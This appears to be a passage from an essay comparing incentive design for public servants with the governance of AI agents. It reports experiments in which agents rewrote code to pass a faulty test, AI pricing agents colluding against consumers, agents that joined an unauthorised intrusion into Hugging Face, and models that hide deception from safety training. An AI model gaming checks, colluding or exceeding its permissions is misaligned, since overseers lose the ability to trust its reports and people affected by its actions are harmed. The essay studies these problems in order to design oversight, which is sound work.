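Tests of ability can help the designer, because an agent can hide abilities it has but cannot demonstrate ones it lacks. If more capable agents are also less biased, the designer can do as well as if she knew everything about them. If more capable agents are more biased, asking agents to reveal themselves is useless, and she should offer them all the same set of permitted actions. The simple payment model had the same difficulty.

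One result from Bergemann and colleagues comes very close to Le Grand's definition of a robust policy. They showed that when a weaker AI system chooses how to reward a stronger one, the designer can restrict the weaker system's choices so that the stronger one takes the action the human wants, whatever the biases of either system. However, they proved this in a deliberately simple setting and assumed that the weaker system can observe the stronger one's bias, perhaps by reading its reasoning. UK AISI's findings suggest that this assumption is becoming harder to satisfy.

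The theory also lets designers offer some rewards of unlimited size at no cost. Governments have no such luxury with doctors.

Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Institutional AI* that training a model to behave well cannot guarantee that it will do so among other agents. They propose relying on public rules instead of private contracts. Their "governance graph" formally maps who may act, what others can observe, which actions carry a penalty, and how the institution records and reviews evidence. Monitors watch the agents as they work, and the institution rewards or punishes the agents under rules they can read. The aim is to make compliance an agent's best choice in every situation.

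A companion paper applies the scheme to AI agents that set prices or output for competing firms and may learn to collude against consumers. It uses a Cournot market, in which each firm chooses how much to produce and the total determines the price. In an invented example, two firms have no costs, and the price is £12 minus £1 for each unit they produce in total. If they compete, each sells 4 units at £4 and makes £16. If they collude, each sells 3 units at £6 and makes £18, a gain of £2. If monitors detect collusion one time in five, a £10 fine on each firm cancels that gain on average, and a larger fine makes competing more profitable.

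The fine works whether the agents planned to collude or ended up colluding while trying to make money, so nobody has to establish their intentions. But it works only on agents that pursue profit. A pricing agent is a fairly easy case because its owner has told it to do so. An agent with some other aim might ignore the fine.

Companies have begun adopting related ideas. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models, which puts human control ahead of finishing a task and requires models to accept being shut down, according to THE Journal. The next month The Next Web reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had advised companies to treat advanced models as they would any powerful insider who might make mistakes or fall under someone else's control. This resembles Hume's advice but covers more, since an employee who makes an honest mistake is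 not a knave. The code depends more on motive than Nadella's advice does, because Microsoft intends a revised version to guide how it develops models, which would make the code partly an attempt to create knights.

Chai (2026), in *Alignment as Institutional Design*, applies the idea inside a single AI system. The system's components would compete for computing resources under rules that make good behaviour the most advantageous option. Chai admits that no institution removes self-interest, and hopes only to make bad behaviour disadvantageous, detectable and correctable. In Chai's account, institutions change the consequences of actions but not preferences. Le Grand, by contrast, objected to Hume mainly on the grounds that institutions can change preferences too.

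### When agents see others cheat

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested how an agent's surroundings affect its conduct. The 17 experiments used 20,111 agents running on six leading models. Each agent received a programming problem for which one of the automatic tests was faulty. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail that test, or report the fault. A cheating agent broke its instructions by writing code to pass the faulty test. Agents in teams could also read a record of their teammates' submissions.

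| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

These figures come from separate experiments, so only the large gaps between them mean much.

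A third of team agents cheated even when the record was empty and they had no bad example to follow. Vaid traced this to one sentence in their instructions, which explained that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Agents working alone with that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents without it cheated in only 4 of 68. Colleagues of Bevan and Scott's golfing surgeon could similarly learn what the system rewards from being told how it works, without following his example.

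Vaid considered two explanations. Acceptance may act as permission, or agents may simply learn a working method from the record. Agents often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning. In one small model, accepted cheats also produced internal activity closer to the pattern for explicit permission than unlabelled cheats did. But agents also copied many rejected cheats, which fits the second explanation better. Cheating also rose from zero to 14 per cent when agents saw six honest teammates fail, which gave them neither permission nor a method.

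Under either explanation, the agents' motives may have stayed the same, as may those of the parents at the Haifa nurseries. Vaid's agents all ran on models that had finished training, so any change had to come from what they read during the task.

The effect also wore off more easily than Le Grand's crowding out might, since a hospital cannot replace a doctor disillusioned by a bonus scheme with a copy of her from before it. Within a single conversation, 70 per cent of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem, compared with 32 per cent of those who had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the rate after an accepted cheat fell to 39 per cent.

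Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 cheated after one warning from an honest agent and 2 after two warnings. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat. In another experiment, 82 per cent of agents still cheated after a warning if the record showed the cheat as accepted, compared with 20 per cent if the record contained no verdict. Designers of such teams should therefore fix the faulty check before relying on appeals to good conduct.

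A model's record in one setting is a poor guide to its behaviour in another. Claude Opus 5.5 seemed unaffected by seeing an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, as a knight would. But the same model cheated about 30 per cent of the time on a set of tests that peralice described.

Groups of agents have also misbehaved outside such experiments. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) describes about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to test in isolation in July 2026. They began to communicate and divide up tasks, and about 700 joined an unauthorised intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Törnberg proposes placing matched groups of agents under different rules and comparing what they do. Le Grand could not have run such an experiment on public services, because no government can put identical doctors into two health services.

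### Does suspicion make a model worse?

If models responded to distrust the way Le Grand and Tena-Sánchez feared people do, strict safeguards could damage the behaviour they were meant to protect.

None of the experiments above tested this directly. In the closest ones, researchers told models they were being evaluated. Hsu and Arnesen found no significant effect, and peralice found that one model cheated less. Neither result suggests that scrutiny makes models behave worse, but telling a model that it is being tested differs from telling it that nobody trusts it. Behaving better under observation could also be what a knave would do.

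Vaid's results suggest one way visible enforcement could backfire. A third of agents cheated after seeing a record of cheats that a reviewer had nearly always rejected, far more than when they worked alone. This fits Tena-Sánchez's point about penalties that reveal other people's cheating. But the record also showed the agents how to cheat, so the result is not clear evidence that suspicion itself did harm.

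Researchers could directly test whether distrust corrupts AI systems by giving copies of a model the same work under the same monitoring and varying only the reason given for the monitoring. They would tell some copies that everyone's work is routinely checked, and others that the operators suspect them of cheating. They would then compare the two groups' behavior on later tasks that gave no sign of monitoring. Until someone does this, the claim that distrust corrupts is much better supported for people than for AI systems.

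### Where the comparison with doctors fails

A quasi-market works on knaves because they already want something that the state can offer. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that the usual ways of managing human agents, such as incentives, monitoring and enforcement, will work on AI systems that make decisions nobody can interpret, at great speed and on a large scale. An AI agent may also have no self-interest for incentives to harness, since it has no mortgage to pay or career to protect. Törnberg points out that reputation is a weak motive for an agent that its operator can copy or replace.

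Pierucci and colleagues also cite some evidence on the other side, including research in which larger models had more consistent preferences and some models valued their own well-being above that of humans in some contexts. They repeat a theoretical argument that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to acquire resources and avoid being shut down. If so, even a system with strange aims might respond to some rewards and penalties, much as people with very different plans all have a use for money. But a designer would still have to find out which rewards mattered to it. Bergemann and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that the agent values the designer's rewards as well as whatever else it wants.

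Restricting an AI agent's permissions limits the harm it can do, whatever its motives. An agent without access to a company's bank account, for example, cannot empty it. Törnberg also wants the people or organisations that operate an agent to be accountable for it. They do have money and reputations to lose, so Le Grand's argument about knights and knaves applies to them in its original form.

AI systems also differ from public servants in how far training can change them. Le Grand dismissed moral re-education as too vague, and a hospital can do little to change the character of a fifty-year-old surgeon. AI developers can adjust a model's dispositions by rewarding the responses that people prefer, though this does not always work. Pierucci and colleagues cite a study in which standard safety training failed to remove deceptive behaviour and gave a false impression of safety. Vaid cites evidence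 that penalising cheating can teach models to conceal it. A developer who trains a model to behave well may therefore be unable to tell whether it has become a knight or a knave that is better at hiding its motives.

Doctors also vary more than copies of a model do. A hospital with eight knights and two knaves can still function. If it replaced all ten with copies of one model, it might get ten knights or ten knaves, as in Le Grand's 1997 version of the argument. Törnberg warns that seemingly independent agents may make the same mistakes because they share an underlying model. Vaid's experiments show that copies can still behave differently when given different inputs, but a hidden flaw in the model could affect them all at once. The worst case therefore deserves more weight for AI agents than for a hospital's staff.

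An AI system's aims may be neither altruistic nor selfish. Pierucci and colleagues describe agents that learned to play a video game called CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agents still ran skilfully to the right-hand end and ignored it. Such an agent is neither a knave pursuing its own profit nor a knight trying to do what its designers wanted. A larger reward for each coin would not have exposed the problem during training, because an agent that ran to the right collected every coin anyway. A policy that worked for both knights and knaves could still fail with this agent. Limiting where the agent may go would work whatever its aim, but someone would first have to know which places to put out of bounds.
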